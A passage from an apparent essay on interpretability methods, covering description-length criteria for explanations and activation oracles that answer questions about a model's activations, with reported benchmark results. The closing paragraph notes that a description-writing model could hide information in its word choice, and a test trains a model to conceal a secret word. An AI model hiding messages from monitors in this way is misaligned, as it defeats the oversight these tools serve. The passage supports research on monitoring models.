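A penalty on the map alone also has an absurd optimum, leaving the network as it is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines an interpretation as a causal model that simplifies a circuit, the part of a network responsible for some behaviour. By this definition, a circuit is an interpretation of itself. The map is then the identity, which takes almost no bits to describe, and every swap of internal values has exactly the predicted effect. This interpretation is perfectly faithful but, as Sun and Toneva remark, "not very useful", because it doesn't help anyone understand the circuit.

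The opposite extreme treats the whole network as a single step from inputs to outputs. This is also faithful to the outputs but leaves out how the network produces them. Sun and Toneva distinguish such cases by how much the circuits that fit an interpretation can differ. If a circuit is its own interpretation and only one map is allowed, no other circuit fits. If the interpretation is a single step and all maps are allowed, every circuit with the same outputs fits. A useful interpretation lies somewhere in between.

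To rule out the circuit as its own explanation, we have to penalize what the map leads to as well as the map. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a total called compositional description length:

bits for the wiring + bits for the components + bits for interpreting the components

The wiring is how the components connect, and the last term is the complexity of translating what they do into human concepts. Someone must also be able to reconstruct each component from its explanation, within a chosen tolerance. This excludes explanations that are true but uninformative, such as calling a component "a mathematical function".

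Their example is a small linear classifier that receives 64 numbers and identifies an animal and its colour. They allow 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each component or wire.

| Description of the classifier | Components and wires | Weights | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large component | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| A shared step that feeds both the animal and colour outputs | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The same, but without the wire from the shared step to the colour output | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

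Breaking up the classifier adds wiring but reduces the weights by more. The last description is also the clearest, because it shows that the classifier computes the colour separately. Removing the wire is legitimate only if the wire had no effect on the output.

These totals leave out the third term, the cost of interpretation. It depends on the person, and the paper gives no general way to calculate it. Gauderis and colleagues prove that a more compact description of the network improves the total only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to the cost of interpretation. To argue that this will usually happen, they rely on explanatory optimism, the conjecture that most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system is understandable to people. If so, the regularities that let a network solve a task would often be the ones people use to think about the task, and compressing the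 network would reveal them.

Their formal results don't depend on the conjecture. They show that compression is guaranteed to help if shorter descriptions in the chosen code are never harder to interpret than longer ones. But that condition is most of what one would like to prove, and checking it would require a measure of how hard a description is to interpret.

The Game of Life predictor that tracks single cells shows how the conjecture could fail. The descriptions of its wiring and components are already very short, so almost all of the explanation's length is in the translation from cells to large objects. Compressing the predictor further would not shorten that translation.

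### Training a language model to read activations

A language model can describe activations in sentences instead of selecting from a fixed dictionary. Early methods, such as Patchscopes and SelfIE, inserted an activation from one model into a prompt for another, often a copy of the same model, and let the second model continue the text. LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains the second model to answer questions about the activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extends this to more varied training tasks.

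Training an activation oracle has three main steps:

1. Run the target model on a text and record its activations.
2. Give the reader, usually a copy of the target model, a question in English, and add the recorded activations to its own after its second layer, scaled to a similar size.
3. Adjust the reader's weights to make the correct answer more probable.

The training questions include conversations about the target's prompt, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the words before or after the recorded activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that more varied training data consistently improved the reader. In one test, they trained a model to give hints about a secret word, such as "tree", without ever saying it. The reader could identify the word from the model's activations.

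At 16 bits per parameter, a reader with 8 billion parameters takes up 128 billion bits, about 16 million times as many as a linear probe on Othello-GPT. That comparison exaggerates the problem because most of these parameters were fixed before anyone chose the questions. If the reader began as a copy of the target, a penalty on relative complexity would count only the changes made in training, so it would also be small.

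The small penalty would be misleading, because the reader also has the target's knowledge of the world. Suppose the activations come from a text about Paris and the question is which country the city is in. The reader can recognize the word "Paris" and supply "France" itself, whether or not the target had computed it. Similarly, if a description language has the rules of Othello built in, even a short map can do most of the computation. A control task with random labels doesn't detect this, because the reader isn't memorizing labels from its training data.

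### Whether the text would have been enough

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) used a text-only baseline to test how much the activations contribute. Privileged information can be obtained by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. The paper compared readers trained on LatentQA data with the same language models before that training. The baseline models received the original text and the question but no activations. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. These are the average scores.

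| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reader, given activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, given activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model, given text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst, even though its answer counted as correct if it appeared in any of many attempts. The trained reader did better than the text-only model on some questions and worse on others. With Llama, it scored 0.84 on athletes' sports, compared with 0.76 for the text-only model, but 0.45 on foods' countries of origin, compared with 0.58.

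Li and colleagues then tested whether a reader could answer questions by first recovering the text. They trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model to answer the question. This method averaged 0.64, the same as the trained reader. That result is expected if activations are lossless, and it means a good score on these questions is no evidence that the reader has found anything in the activations except the text.

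The results don't show that readers work this way. When the reader and target start as the same model, a copy given only the text can repeat the target's calculations. Its internal states would then contain much the same information as the recorded activations, so the two methods could perform equally well even if the reader faithfully reported what the target's activations encode. A test can distinguish these explanations only if the target has information that the reader lacks, or the reverse.

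Li and colleagues designed such a test and found that readers often answered from their own knowledge when the target lacked the relevant fact. These answers appear to describe the target but reflect what the reader knows. Using a different model as the reader does not easily solve this problem. When Ministral was trained to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six kinds of fact, although it could answer most of the questions from the text.

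### Questions that the text doesn't answer

Karvonen and other developers of activation oracles have since accepted that readers may just reconstruct the text. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), including Karvonen, call this a confound that makes readers hard to evaluate. They changed the training questions so that reconstructing the text would be less useful. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but one that the activations might answer, for instance because the target had already begun to plan its next step.

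On their own tests, where zero is chance, the new questions raised the reader's score from 0.244 to 0.310. Using activations from several layers, training on text the target had written, and adding the activations more strongly raised it to 0.435.

In one test, the reader had to explain why the model Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given activations from only the last token, and 2.10 when given those from the last 50 tokens. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it was given the full text and asked the same question. We would expect this result if activations help, but some of the oracle's advantage may come from its special training in answering questions, which the text-only baseline lacked. A stricter comparison would train a second reader on the same questions with text in place of activations. It would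 also let a copy of Qwen3-8B continue the reasoning several times, since the continuations may show what the model was about to do.

Readers also invent details. The new training questions at first made this more common, because the reader gave more specific answers that could be wrong. The other changes then raised its score for avoiding invented details from 68.8% to 84.6%. Another remedy is to ask the same question repeatedly and keep only consistent answers. In the game with a secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those answers were correct. This filter removes random errors but not errors the reader makes consistently, so it works best alongside tests where people know the answer.

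The secret word is a good test for privileged information because the target learned it in training and the reader did not. The target's hints could still reveal the word, so a text-only reader should be given the same hints for comparison.

Simple probes are another useful baseline. Bauer and colleagues gave their reader extra training on several narrow tasks, such as predicting features of a model's reasoning, and it never did better than a linear probe. A probe is therefore the better choice when people can state the question in advance and label examples, because it can add far less knowledge of its own. The case for a language model is stronger when people don't know what to look for, or when a model doesn't write down its reasoning.

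Bauer and colleagues expect better readers to come from natural language autoencoders, a 2026 method in which one model describes activations in text and another reconstructs the activations from that text. People don't need to supply correct answers, and a description that fits any text equally well would help little with reconstruction. But the model that writes the descriptions could hide information in its choice of words, as could a reporter rewarded for helping a second AI. A description could therefore allow an excellent reconstruction even if its plain English meaning was false.
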